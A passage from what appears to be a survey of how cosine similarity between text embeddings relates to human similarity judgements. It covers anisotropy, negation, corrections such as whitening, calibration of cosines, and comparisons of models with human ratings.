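| Model and vector | Average cosine of random or unrelated pairs |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.99 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.99 |
| BLOOM-560M | 0.86 |
| StarEncoder, lowest layer | 0.94 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, lowest layer | 0.84 |
| CodeLlama, lowest layer | 0.74 |
| DeBERTa | 0.924 |
| BGE | 0.520 |
| mpnet | 0.111 |
| Mamba, final state | 0.9999 |
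| Mamba, average over tokens | 0.453 |

Contrastive training probably accounts for the lower averages of BGE and mpnet. The two rows for Mamba show that anisotropy also depends on which vector a researcher extracts. It varies by layer too. In Llama models, according to *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025), cosines jump in the second layer, fall back, stay fairly level through the middle layers and usually rise again near the end. Anisotropy is not inevitable, since Machina and Mercer (2024, cited by You) found nearly even spreads of directions in some larger transformers.

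A model can have a high average cosine and still rank pairs correctly. To find out when the ranking is wrong, Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, compared the cosine with 18 other measures on 19 models and seven datasets, including the STS Benchmark and SICK-R. In ten models, no single dimension held more than 1% of the variance, and the best alternative's Spearman correlation was only 0.001 higher than the cosine's. In the other nine, the difference averaged 0.055. One measure that did well was the rank correlation between two vectors' entries, which ignores how far the largest entry exceeds the rest.

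GPT-2 was the most extreme case, with 41% of the variance in one dimension and an average cosine of 0.996 between random sentences. Across the 19 models, the advantage of the alternatives correlated at 0.95 with the share of variance in the largest dimension, but at only 0.69 with the average cosine of random pairs. This fits the difference between a constant shared part and one that varies. (Without GPT-2, the correlation of 0.95 falls to 0.91.)

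Parupudi then removed the ten directions with the most variance. In the nine crowded models, the cosine's average correlation with the datasets' scores rose from 0.324 to 0.417, and the alternatives' advantage over the cosine shrank by 87%. Removing ten random directions shrank it by only 10%. This is good evidence that a few directions cause the problem, although removing them also removes any information they hold. In the other ten models, the same step made the cosine slightly worse.

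The kind of training a model has had is a useful but unreliable clue to how crowded its vectors are. E5-Mistral had contrastive training, yet its vectors are crowded, while multilingual BERT did not, and its vectors are well spread.

Anisotropic models may still hold and use plenty of information that some measurements miss. Holmström and colleagues found that in some layers of Qwen3, SmolLM3 and the larger BLOOM models, two directions held 98% of the variance. In the models where they tested this, a classifier using only those two directions did no better than chance at identifying which of ten languages a text was in, while one using only the remaining directions was 96% to 99% accurate. Despite their anisotropy, Qwen3 and SmolLM3 were also the best at applying what they had learned in English to other languages.

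The dominant dimensions can also help a model predict text. In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) examined the last layer of eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Each model had 4 to 38 dimensions, out of several thousand, whose values were among the most extreme 1% for at least half of the inputs. Setting these dimensions to zero reduced Qwen's accuracy at predicting the next token from 49.9% to 32.2% and Llama's from 49.2% to 41.8%. Zeroing the same number of random dimensions had almost no effect. In most of the models, the extreme dimensions made common tokens such as *the* and *in* more likely.

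This seems to conflict with Timkey and van Schijndel's finding that the dominant dimensions had little effect on predictions. But they studied older models and removed one dimension at a time, whereas Macocco and colleagues removed all the extreme ones together. In OPT and Gemma, two of the eight models, removing them all still made hardly any difference. Where the dimensions do matter, they help predict common words, which is of little use for comparing meanings. This is another reason to be wary of the last layer of a generative model.

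The length of a text can also affect its cosines. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* found that in DeBERTa, random pairs of comments had an average cosine of 0.879 when the comments were under 15 words and 0.970 when they were over 120. When the study cut the same 20,000 comments to lengths from 10 to 150 words, its measure of their overall similarity in BGE rose with length from 0.452 to 0.612, so the effect was not due to long comments being about different things. The vectors of longer texts lay closer to the direction that all the vectors share. This would be expected for vectors averaged over tokens, because averaging keeps what the tokens have in common and partly cancels their differences.

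In a dataset that mixes short and long sentences, cosine may therefore rank pairs of long sentences too high. Length can also distort comparisons between languages. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* found that, in one layer of Qwen2.5-Coder, the correlation between a programming language's average code length and its cosine with English had an absolute value of 0.96.

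### Negation

Text encoders give a high cosine to "I go to school" and "I do not go to school", although the sentences contradict each other. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) attributes this to models learning meaning from context (the distributional hypothesis), because the two sentences contain nearly the same words in nearly the same contexts. Opposites such as *smart* and *dumb* also appear in similar contexts, but people rate them as very dissimilar. A sentence and its negation are closely related, so a high score would be reasonable in a test of relatedness but not in a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing.

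Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, studied a deployed check meant to detect when rewriting an instruction had changed its meaning. The check raised an alarm if the cosine fell below 0.60. It missed all 56 changes of meaning in the test, whose cosines ranged from 0.832 to 0.9997. One rewrite changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" in an instruction about patients with chest pain, and the cosine was 0.96. The check did even worse on changes of quantity and changes from *must* to *should* than on negation.

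Much of the difficulty comes from wording, because reversing an instruction may mean changing only one word, while a faithful paraphrase can replace nearly every word. "Withhold the study drug" and "administer the study drug" share three of their five distinct words, an overlap of 0.6. In Frias's material, the typical overlap with the original was about 0.72 for a reversal and 0.06 for a full paraphrase. Frias tested nine encoder set-ups on two tasks, and in 13 of the 18 combinations, every reversal had a higher cosine than every paraphrase.

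Frias also compared reversals with paraphrases that had the same word overlap with the original. The two best encoders then gave the paraphrase the higher cosine 79% to 90% of the time, where chance would be 50%, so the earlier result does not prove that encoders ignore negation. The encoder in the deployed check stayed near chance. The tests used only ten original sentences per task, but they show why a dataset for testing negation has to control for shared words.

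Other evidence suggests that models represent negation but the cosine gives it little weight. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) examined the text encoder of a model that matches text with images. Adding *not* to a phrase moved its vector in a fairly consistent direction, with an average cosine of 0.62 between the shifts for different concepts. The shift was only 31% as long as the original vector, so if both vectors have length 1, the cosine between a phrase and its negation is 1 − 0.31²/2 = 0.95. A classifier could use the direction of the shift to detect negation, but the cosine combines it with everything else in the vector.

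### Meaning carried by vector length

A vector's length may also reflect certainty or importance, according to You, but the cosine discards it. The dot product keeps this information because it equals the cosine multiplied by both lengths.

Suppose a search query's vector has length 1. One document's vector has length 1 and a cosine of 0.8 with the query, and another's has length 2 and a cosine of 0.6. The cosine ranks the first document higher, but the dot products are 0.8 and 1.2, so the dot product ranks the second higher. The query's length multiplies both dot products equally, so it doesn't affect the order.

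In *When Does Embedding Magnitude Matter?*, Feng and Watanabe (2026) tested whether the length of a document's vector helps in search. They trained several encoders with the cosine, the dot product, and two measures that divide by the length of only one of the vectors. With one encoder, Contriever, keeping the document vector's length raised the score on a set of difficult searches from 7.4 to 12.7 out of 100, but only from 57.0 to 57.5 on searches like those in the training data. Length helped only after suitable training, and it worsened the rankings of a Qwen model that had not learned to use it.

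Feng and Watanabe found that the cosine works better for judging whether two sentences mean the same. They attribute this to symmetry. Unlike a query and a document, the two sentences in a similarity test are interchangeable, but a measure that divides by only one length gives a different score when they are swapped. Parupudi's results also favour ignoring length in such tests, because the plain dot product did worst of all 19 measures and trailed the cosine by 0.082.

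Human similarity judgements are not always symmetric, however, as Tversky showed with North Korea and China. A measure that keeps one vector's length could in principle give different scores depending on the order of comparison. Feng and Watanabe tested their measure on tasks such as search and recommendation, so their results do not show whether these differences would match those in human judgements.

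## Correcting and calibrating the cosine

The simplest corrections need no human ratings and change a model's vectors before researchers compute cosines. Researchers can also keep the vectors unchanged and convert each cosine to the scale of human ratings, or use ratings to learn a new measure of similarity.

### Transforming the vectors

Subtracting the mean removes the part that all vectors share. If μ is the average of a large sample of vectors, each vector x becomes

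x̃ = x − μ

This leaves alone any entry that varies much more than the others and so still dominates the cosine. Standardising divides each entry by its standard deviation σⱼ across the sample, so that all entries have the same variance:

(xⱼ − μⱼ) / σⱼ

Standardising also cancels the arbitrary rescaling of axes that Steck and colleagues described, because multiplying an entry by 10 in every vector also multiplies its standard deviation by 10. But it gives every entry the same weight, including those that barely vary and may hold mostly noise.

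Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, proposed removing the dominant directions altogether. They subtract the mean, find the k directions along which the vectors vary most, u₁ to uₖ, and take away each vector's component along them:

x̃ − (u₁ · x̃)u₁ − … − (uₖ · x̃)uₖ

They reported gains on tests of word and sentence similarity. *Unsupervised Post-processing of Word Vectors via Conceptor Negation* (2018) gives their reasoning that the top directions seem to reflect how common a word is more than what it means. *Effect of Post-processing on Contextualized Word Representations* (2021) applies the method to contextual embeddings, with k set by the researcher. Like the layer, k should be chosen on separate data.

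An invented example shows how the three methods can differ. Suppose the first entry of each vector reflects a word's frequency and the second is 1 for animals and −1 for vehicles. The vectors are (14, 1) for *cat*, (6, 1) for *dog*, (14, −1) for *car* and (6, −1) for *truck*. Their mean is (10, 0), and the standard deviations of the two entries are 4 and 1.

| Vectors | *cat* becomes | Cosine of *cat* and *dog* | Cosine of *cat* and *car* |
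|---|---|---|---|
| original | (14, 1) | 0.996 | 0.990 |
| mean subtracted | (4, 1) | −0.88 | 0.88 |
| standardised | (1, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| top direction removed | (0, 1) | 1 | −1 |

Subtracting the mean makes the result worse here, because frequency still varies four times as much as the entry that carries the meaning. Removing the top direction solves the problem, but if the first entry had held the animal's or vehicle's size instead of frequency, the same step would have removed useful information.

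Whitening goes further and equalises the variance in every direction. It uses the covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each entry varies and how the entries vary together:

z = Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ)

Whitening finds the directions of variation and divides each vector's component along a direction by the standard deviation in that direction. Suppose two entries each have variance 1 and correlate at 0.8. The variance is then 1.8 along the direction in which they rise together and 0.2 along the direction in which they differ. Whitening divides the first component by 1.34 and the second by 0.45, which triples the weight of the difference relative to the shared part. This helps if the two entries count the same property twice, but hurts if their difference is noise.

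### When whitening helps

Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, whitened the vectors of seven models, using up to 100,000 vocabulary items or sentences from Wikipedia to estimate μ and Σ. They chose a version called ZCA because it moves the vectors as little as possible. This choice does not affect the cosines, since all forms of full whitening differ only by a rotation. Average cosines between random vectors fell to 0.04 or less in every model. The Spearman correlations with human ratings changed as follows:

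| Model | Average cosine before | WordSim-353 | SimLex-999 | STS Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.997 | 0.26 → 0.62 | 0.10 → 0.41 | 0.43 → 0.60 |
| RoBERTa | 0.954 | 0.45 → 0.56 | 0.27 → 0.46 | 0.65 → 0.65 |
| BERT | 0.821 | 0.56 → 0.66 | 0.41 → 0.47 | 0.63 → 0.58 |
| SimCSE (RoBERTa) | 0.475 | 0.54 → 0.53 | 0.44 → 0.41 | 0.85 → 0.81 |
| SimCSE (BERT) | 0.386 | 0.72 → 0.73 | 0.54 → 0.55 | 0.84 → 0.79 |
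| GloVe | 0.192 | 0.48 → 0.59 | 0.30 → 0.38 | 0.56 → 0.60 |
| word2vec | 0.059 | 0.69 → 0.66 | 0.44 → 0.47 | 0.71 → 0.68 |

Whitening helped GPT-2 most, but Ono and colleagues used only the last layer of each transformer, and GPT-2's last layer represents word meaning poorly. Derby and colleagues had reached 0.56 on SimLex-999 with an early layer of a larger GPT-2, so choosing a better layer may help more than whitening the last one. The two SimCSE encoders, whose contrastive training had already spread out their vectors, did not improve significantly on words and got worse on sentences.

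Ren, Sun and Liang (2025), in *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings*, found a similar pattern in five other encoders tested on hundreds of tasks such as classification and search. Whitening lowered every encoder's average score, by 0.64 to 5.18 percentage points. Removing only the direction of the mean changed the averages by between −0.05 and +0.69 points, and removing a random direction had almost no effect.

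Ren and colleagues remove each vector's component along the mean μ instead of subtracting μ itself, so an error in the estimated length of μ has no effect. If the true mean is (10, 0) and the estimate is (9, 0), subtraction turns (10, 1) into (1, 1), whereas removing the component gives (0, 1). However, this also removes any real differences between texts along that direction. The method gave better search results than subtraction for 35 of 38 encoders and better classification for 23.

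The mean also depends on the input. For one encoder, Ren and colleagues found that the mean over ten languages pointed in nearly the same direction as the English mean (a cosine of 0.97), but when they added a prompt that asked for classification, the new mean had a cosine of 0.87 with the original. Researchers who use a prompt should therefore estimate the mean with the same prompt.

These results are weaker evidence about cosines than they seem. For the encoder with the largest mean, subtracting μ raised the average score by 0.59 points when Ren and colleagues then rescaled the vectors to length 1, but by only 0.07 when they did not. Rescaling cannot change a cosine, so most of the 0.59-point gain must come from tasks that use the vectors in other ways, such as training a classifier on them.

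A correction can also reverse a study's conclusion. Ono and colleagues examined a bias test that compares how close two groups of words are to pleasant and unpleasant words. In GPT-2's original vectors, weapons were more strongly associated with pleasant words than musical instruments were, with an effect size of −0.87. After whitening, the effect size was +1.05, which matches people's view that instruments are more pleasant. Across seven models and ten such tests, 22 of the 70 results gained or lost statistical significance, and 8 of the 12 that lost it concerned racial associations of names. Whitening also improved GPT-2's agreement with human similarity ratings, which is a reason to trust its whitened vectors more. There is less reason to trust the whitened vectors for word2vec, where three results lost significance, because whitening lowered the model's agreement with people on two of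 the three datasets.

### Translating a cosine into a human rating

None of these transformations gives a particular cosine a fixed meaning. *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (Tacheny, 2026) leaves the vectors unchanged and fits a function that converts each encoder's cosines into human ratings. It covers six common encoders, using the STS Benchmark's 5,749 training pairs for fitting and its 1,379 test pairs for evaluation, with the ratings rescaled from 0–5 to 0–1.

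All six encoders ranked the test pairs about equally well, with Spearman correlations of 0.813 to 0.864. But the same cosine corresponded to very different human ratings depending on the encoder. Pairs with a cosine near 0.8 had an average human rating of 0.763 for one encoder and 0.189 for another. People rated 24.5% of the test pairs at 0.8 or more, but the share of pairs with a cosine that high ranged from 17.5% to 84.5% across the encoders.

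The expected calibration error (ECE) measures this mismatch. Tacheny sorts the pairs into ten bins by score, takes the gap between the average score and the average human rating in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of pairs:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |average rating in bin b − average score in bin b|

Here n_b is the number of pairs in bin b and N is the total. Suppose that 60 of 100 pairs fall in a bin with an average cosine of 0.85 and an average rating of 0.45, and the other 40 fall in a bin with an average cosine of 0.95 and an average rating of 0.85. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.40 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.28. A useful score needs a good ranking as well as a low ECE, because a function that gave every pair the average rating of the whole dataset would have an ECE near 0 but could not tell similar pairs from dissimilar ones.

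For each encoder, Tacheny fits three kinds of function by minimising the squared difference from the human ratings. All three are increasing, so a pair with a higher cosine never gets a lower calibrated score.

- The sigmoid is an S-shaped curve, g(s) = 1/(1 + e^−(as + b)), where s is the cosine. The number a sets how steeply the curve rises and b sets where.
- Beta calibration has three parameters, so the curve can rise at different rates near the top and the bottom. With u = (s + 1)/2, it is g(s) = 1/(1 + e^−(c + a ln u − b ln(1 − u))), where a and b are positive.
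- Isotonic regression fits the best set of rising steps, with no fixed shape. If four pairs in order of cosine have ratings of 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.9, it replaces the two that are out of order by their average, which gives 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.9.

For an encoder whose cosines cluster near the top of the range, a sigmoid might have a = 20 and b = −17. A cosine of 0.8 then becomes 0.27, and one of 0.9 becomes 0.73. With a = 6 and b = −3, which would suit an encoder whose cosines are more spread out, 0.8 becomes 0.86.

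The three functions gave similar results on the test pairs, with an ECE between 0.013 and 0.039 for every encoder. The table shows the figures for the sigmoid. Precision is the share of pairs scoring at least 0.8 that people also rated at least 0.8.

| Encoder | Spearman correlation | ECE, raw | ECE, calibrated | Precision, raw | Precision, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| paraphrase-mpnet | 0.861 | 0.087 | 0.018 | 67.2% | 83.2% |
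| all-MiniLM | 0.819 | 0.084 | 0.025 | 63.9% | 85.0% |
| all-mpnet | 0.813 | 0.042 | 0.039 | 73.4% | 80.3% |
| bge-base | 0.859 | 0.220 | 0.025 | 52.3% | 84.9% |
| e5-base | 0.864 | 0.354 | 0.016 | 29.6% | 84.7% |
| gte-base | 0.854 | 0.359 | 0.021 | 29.0% | 82.8% |

With all three functions included, precision rose from 29–73% to 79–86%. The average difference between two encoders' scores for the same pair also fell, from 0.181 to 0.073–0.078.

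The higher precision comes from a stricter threshold, not from encoders that are better at recognising similar sentences. Every calibrated threshold corresponds to a threshold on the raw cosine. For the crowded encoder in the example, a calibrated score of 0.8 corresponds to a cosine of 0.92, so a raw threshold of 0.92 would have selected the same pairs. A stricter threshold can also miss similar pairs. The published percentages imply that, at a raw threshold of 0.8, e5-base found nearly all of the pairs that people rated 0.8 or higher, but all-mpnet found only about half. Tacheny does not report these shares after calibration.

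The choice of function matters mainly for very similar pairs. A cosine cannot exceed 1, so a sigmoid score cannot exceed the sigmoid's value at 1, which is 0.95 in both examples above. In Tacheny's test, no sigmoid score reached 0.9, so a threshold of 0.9 would have accepted nothing. Beta calibration and isotonic regression can produce higher scores, but isotonic regression creates ties and needs more rated pairs.

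### Why calibration cannot repair a wrong order

Calibrating cosines with an increasing function cannot move one pair above another that had a higher cosine. In the deployed check that Frias studied, a reversed medical instruction had a cosine of 0.96 with the original. Such a calibration might lower that score, but any paraphrase with a cosine below 0.96 would still score no higher than the reversal.

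For the same reason, calibration cannot make two encoders agree completely. Tacheny compared how two encoders ordered every combination of two sentence pairs and found that they disagreed on 8.0% to 14.8% of the combinations, depending on the encoders. At least one encoder must be wrong each time, unless people rate the two pairs equally. A function that could fall as well as rise could change the order, but it would still give all pairs with the same cosine the same score, so it could not separate a reversal from a paraphrase at 0.96 either.

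### Why the values did not transfer

Tacheny then applied the same functions, without refitting them, to 9,927 pairs from SICK-R and 5,231 from STR-2022. The calibrated scores were too low on both, with an ECE of 0.064 to 0.111 on SICK-R and 0.079 to 0.140 on STR-2022. For some encoders, calibration increased the error. On STR-2022, it raised the ECE of all-mpnet from 0.046 to about 0.14, but lowered that of e5-base from 0.340 to about the same level.

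All six encoders erred in the same direction, which suggests that the cause lies in the ratings or the sentences. The STS Benchmark measures similarity, but the other two datasets measure relatedness, on which many pairs would score higher. This difference would explain why the errors were largest in the middle of the scale and almost vanished near 0.8, where sentences are close to paraphrases and should score high on both measures.

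Best-worst scaling may add to the problem in STR-2022, because it makes the scores average about 0.5 whatever sentences the dataset contains. A score of 0.5 therefore marks a pair in the middle of that dataset rather than a fixed degree of relatedness. Tacheny cannot separate these explanations, because the sentences, the instructions and the mix of easy and hard pairs all changed together. Having people rate the same sentences for both similarity and relatedness would help separate them.

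The encoders were still comparable with one another. On SICK-R the average difference between two encoders fell from 0.169 to at most 0.078, and on STR-2022 from 0.232 to at most 0.085. A calibration fitted on one dataset can therefore help someone replace one encoder with another, but a score of 0.8 has its intended meaning only for judgements like those used to fit the calibration.

### Comparing words on one scale at a time

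A single cosine cannot express that dolphins and alligators are alike in size but not in how dangerous they are. Grand, Blank and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features*, separate such properties by placing words along a line between opposites. For size, they subtract each of the vectors for *small*, *little* and *tiny* from each of those for *large*, *big* and *huge*, and average the nine differences to get a direction d. A word's position on the scale is

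w · d / ‖d‖

where w is the word's vector. If d is (3, 4), for example, a word at (5, 5) scores 35/5 = 7 and one at (1, 2) scores 11/5 = 2.2.

Grand and colleagues compared these positions with people's ratings in 52 combinations of a category and a property, such as animals by size or clothing by wealth. They used GloVe vectors and 25 raters for each combination. The median correlation was 0.47, but correlations ranged from −0.15 for the cost of cities to 0.94 for the gender of first names. Disagreement among raters explains little of this, since the median reliability of the ratings was 0.94. When Grand and colleagues used only one end of the line, such as the average of *large*, *big* and *huge*, the median correlation fell to 0.06.

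The method also works on the static input vectors of recent language models. In *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025) used ten pairs of opposites for each of 28 scales, such as kind–cruel, and compared the results for 301 words with ratings from a survey of 1,750 people. The correlations for the Gemma 3 models ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7.

Whitening the vectors first reduced the average correlation by about 20%. Kozlowski and colleagues argue that the correlation fell because people's scales overlap. For instance, people tend to describe the same things as soft and kind. The models' directions overlap in a similar way, and whitening removes much of this overlap. Some of the unevenness that whitening corrects may therefore be part of how people organise meaning.

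### Learning a measure from ratings

Semantic projection needs someone to choose the opposites, but not to train anything on ratings. Erk and Apidianaki (2024), in *Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space with Human Judgments*, note that opposites can give a poor direction, such as one that makes bees and ants too large. They look instead for a direction f for which each word's position matches its human rating y, up to a change of scale:

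w · f / ‖f‖ ≈ c·y + b

The numbers c and b are fitted along with f. In one version, the training also penalises directions that differ greatly from those given by the opposites. Combining the two sources worked markedly better than using opposites alone, especially where the opposites had done badly.

Researchers can fit a general measure of similarity in the same way. The simplest version gives each entry its own weight and replaces the dot product with Σⱼ wⱼuⱼvⱼ, which Richie and Bhatia tried in 2021 on static vectors. Apallius de Vos and colleagues' formula, uᵀDv, also allows weights for combinations of entries. Whitening is a special case of it, in which D is the inverse of the covariance matrix and so comes from the vectors alone. Apallius de Vos and colleagues learned D from ratings of 2,418 word pairs in eight categories, then tested the result on other pairs from those categories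 and on two older datasets. The Spearman correlations were:

| Vectors | Same categories: cosine | Learned | SimLex-999 nouns: cosine | Learned | WordSim-353: cosine | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.11 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| GPT-2 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| word2vec | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| GloVe | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.56 |

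The learned measure always performed best on the categories it was learned from. On the other datasets, it brought a large gain only for BERT, whose plain cosines had performed worst.

Taroni and colleagues used a smaller version for French spatial prepositions. They defined the similarity of two phrases as the share of participants who had sorted both into the same pile. They then learned a matrix P that reduces each vector from 4,096 entries to a few, and predicted the similarity by a dot product:

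similarity(x, y) = (Px) · (Py)

| Measure | Spearman correlation with people |
|---|---|
| cosine of standardised vectors | 0.08 |
| ridge regression on features of each pair | 0.65 |
| P with 1 output entry | 0.26 |
| P with 5 | 0.78 |
| P with 20 | 0.75 |
| P with 100 | 0.58 |

With more entries, P can more easily fit accidents of the training data, which probably explains the decline after five. Taroni and colleagues call the study a pilot. The participants were their colleagues, who may have grouped phrases partly because the phrases contained the same preposition.

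### What a fitted measure can establish

A correlation of 0.78 after fitting may show what someone can read out of a model's vectors rather than how the model arranges meaning. If the plain cosine gives 0.08, the human-like arrangement may come largely from P. Erk and Apidianaki raise this worry about their own method and note that it also applies to classifiers trained on a model's vectors.

The usual reply is that a fitted measure could not predict ratings it was not trained on unless the vectors held the relevant information. This reply is good if the test uses new words. With 300-entry vectors, some direction will almost always reproduce the ratings of 50 training words exactly, even if the vectors are random. But random vectors would not help predict the rating of a new word. Erk and Apidianaki test their directions on words left out of the fitting.

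The reply is much weaker if the test pairs are new but the phrases in them are not. Taroni and colleagues had 30 phrases, which form 435 pairs, and in describing the test they do not specify whether they held out phrases or pairs. If they held out a sixth of the pairs, each phrase would still have appeared in about 24 training pairs. Because each vector has 4,096 entries, P can map 30 phrases to almost any 30 points. The fit could therefore have placed each phrase according to its training pairs, with the vectors serving only to tell the phrases apart. Random vectors might then have scored well too. The same concern applies to the results of Apallius de Vos and colleagues within their eight categories, because they held out pairs whose words could appear in the training data. BERT's improvement on SimLex-999 and WordSim-353 is better evidence that its vectors held information the cosine had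 missed. Researchers can check for the problem by holding out whole words, or by repeating the fit with random vectors in place of the model's.

Kozlowski and colleagues tested whether the model uses the information, which even a sound test on new words cannot show. They moved a word's input vector along one scale by 35% of its length, restored the original length and prompted the model to choose which of two opposites goes with the word. Moving *winter* towards *beautiful*, for instance, also made the model more likely to choose *kind* over *cruel*. Across the scales, these side effects grew with the cosine between the two directions, reaching about 10 percentage points in the smallest Gemma model. The model's answers therefore depend on the directions, and the cosines between them help predict the side effects.

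Kozlowski and colleagues derived their directions from pairs of opposites, but researchers could run the same experiment on a direction fitted to ratings. If the direction predicted people's ratings but moving words along it left the model's answers unchanged, the model would probably not be using that direction to answer questions about the property.

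## How closely models match people

How well a language model matches people depends on the question, and on whether researchers compare its vectors or prompt it for an answer. On word triplets, the vectors of even small models match the majority's choice about as often as individual people do. The vectors of most generative models barely agree with people on how typical a robin or a penguin is of birds. Prompted answers match people better as models get larger, and they agree least with people on how words relate to bodily movement.

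### Word triplets

Linhardt and colleagues tested 32 models from six families. Seventeen had only been pretrained to predict text, and 15 had also been instruction-tuned to follow requests. They compared cosines on 2,539 triplets and also prompted the instruction-tuned models to name the word closer in meaning to the anchor. The table shows choice accuracy, which is how often a model matched the majority of people, for some of the models. For the vectors, it uses each model's best layer.

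| Model (parameters) | Vectors, pretrained | Vectors, instruction-tuned | Prompted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenELM (450 million) | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion) | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 2 (2 billion) | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 2 (9 billion) | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Minitron (4 billion) | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
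| Qwen 2.5 (0.5 billion) | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Qwen 2.5 (1.5 billion) | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 2.5 (3 billion) | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Individual people match the majority 82% of the time, and the vectors of 26 of the 32 models come within five percentage points of that. The same 26 score above a baseline of 0.74, obtained by comparing words by how strongly people experience them through each sense and part of the body.

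Model size made little difference to how closely the vectors matched human judgements. The best pretrained model was OpenELM with 450 million parameters. The four pretrained Qwen models scored almost the same, although the largest has 14 times as many parameters as the smallest. The largest model in the study has only 9 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for today's biggest models.

Prompted answers improved steadily with model size. The smallest Qwen and Llama models did no better than guessing, although at least 96% of their answers were in the right format. OpenELM scored zero because it never gave an answer in that format, so its score is not evidence about what it represents. The dataset originally lists people's choice first in 70% of the triplets, so a model that always named the first option would score 0.70. Linhardt and colleagues avoided this by randomising the order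 of the options and averaging three runs.

Instruction tuning seems to have brought the Qwen and Minitron vectors much closer to human judgement, while the match for Llama and OpenELM changed by 0.02 at most. But only the instruction-tuned models processed the words in a chat format, which surrounds each word with other tokens, and some of the gain may come from those tokens. Giving the pretrained models the same chat format would help separate the two effects.

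The layers that best matched human judgements varied by model family. In OpenELM with 1.1 billion parameters, agreement rose almost steadily through the first two thirds of the network. Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters had two peaks, which instruction tuning largely flattened. In general, agreement kept rising until the later layers, whereas Derby and colleagues had found the best match with word ratings in GPT-2's early layers. The scores for the best layers are slightly too high, because Linhardt and colleagues chose those layers using the test triplets.

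### What the human baseline means

A model that scores 0.82 matches the majority as often as a typical person does, but it may disagree with the majority on different triplets. Suppose that everyone agrees on 50 of 100 triplets and that 64% of people choose the majority's answer on each of the other 50. The average person then scores 0.82 and disagrees with the majority only on the divided triplets. A model could also score 0.82 by missing nine of the divided triplets and nine on which everyone agrees. A model that had learned the consensus perfectly would score above 0.82, because it would match the majority more often than one person does.

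Models miss some triplets that most people find easy. Every pretrained model chose *rat* for *cat* and *dishwasher* for *dryer*, while most people chose *meow* and *lint*. Linhardt and colleagues suggest that people sometimes choose by association, while models more often choose something of the same type. This would fit the distributional hypothesis, since *rat* can replace *cat* in many sentences where *meow* cannot. But the evidence is a short list of examples, which the researchers selected because people agreed strongly and the models all chose the other word.

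Models with higher choice accuracy were also better at indicating how divided people were, although the correlation stayed below 0.4 and model size made no difference. Some of the shortfall is due to chance, because votes from as few as 17 people give only a rough estimate of how divided opinion is.

### Choosing between two pairs

Text encoders did less well when Li and colleagues asked people to choose which of two pairs was more similar. The seven tested agreed with people on 57% to 69% of choices between pairs of words, and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large did best. Five models that embed both text and images agreed with people on 59% to 64% of choices between pairs of images but did worst on pairs of words, where some fell below 50%.

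There were only 100 different text comparisons, so the margin of error for one encoder is about nine percentage points either way. People also disagreed a lot. Two raters agreed only 52.8% of the time, but that figure comes mostly from comparisons that mixed words with images, since the text comparisons had about nine answers each. Even among comparisons with more than ten answers, the published variance implies that on average at most about 72% of people gave the more common answer.

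It is hard to say how far the best encoder falls short of the best possible score, because Li and colleagues describe scoring against individual answers in their methods but against the majority's choice in one of their results. A score of 69% would be close to the best possible if the encoders had to predict individual answers, but would leave much more room for improvement if they had to predict the majority's choice.

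Ji, Bergey and colleagues (2025), in *Ad hoc conventions generalize to new referents*, used a similar test to choose an encoder for studying conversation. In their experiment, 151 pairs of people played a game in which one partner described an abstract shape and the other had to find it among ten. The researchers used cosines to track how alike the partners' descriptions became. To check that these cosines reflected human judgement, they had 31 other people compare two pairs of descriptions and say which pair was more similar in meaning, or that they were equally similar. Across 1,447 comparisons, most of them judged by one person, the encoders matched people at these rates:

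| Encoder | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 | 83.6% |
| Sentence-BERT | 66.1% |
| CLIP, further trained on descriptions of such shapes | 64.8% |

The scoring rule probably exaggerates OpenAI's lead. When a person answered "equally similar", Ji and colleagues counted the encoder as correct if its two cosines differed by less than 0.1. This favours an encoder whose cosines lie close together. Suppose people call 40 of 100 comparisons equal, and two encoders each pick the right pair in 45 of the other 60. The one whose cosines never differ by as much as 0.1 gets all 40 equal cases right and scores 85%. The other, with more widely spread cosines, might get only 20 of the equal cases right and score 65%, although it is just as good at telling which pair is closer.

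Ji and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to each encoder's cosine differences, which removed the need for the fixed threshold of 0.1. OpenAI's encoder still predicted people's answers best, by a small margin. The average probability that the statistical model gave to people's actual answers was, in relative terms, less than 1% lower with Sentence-BERT and about 1% lower with CLIP. The three encoders may therefore be much closer than the percentages suggest.

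### Scales between opposites

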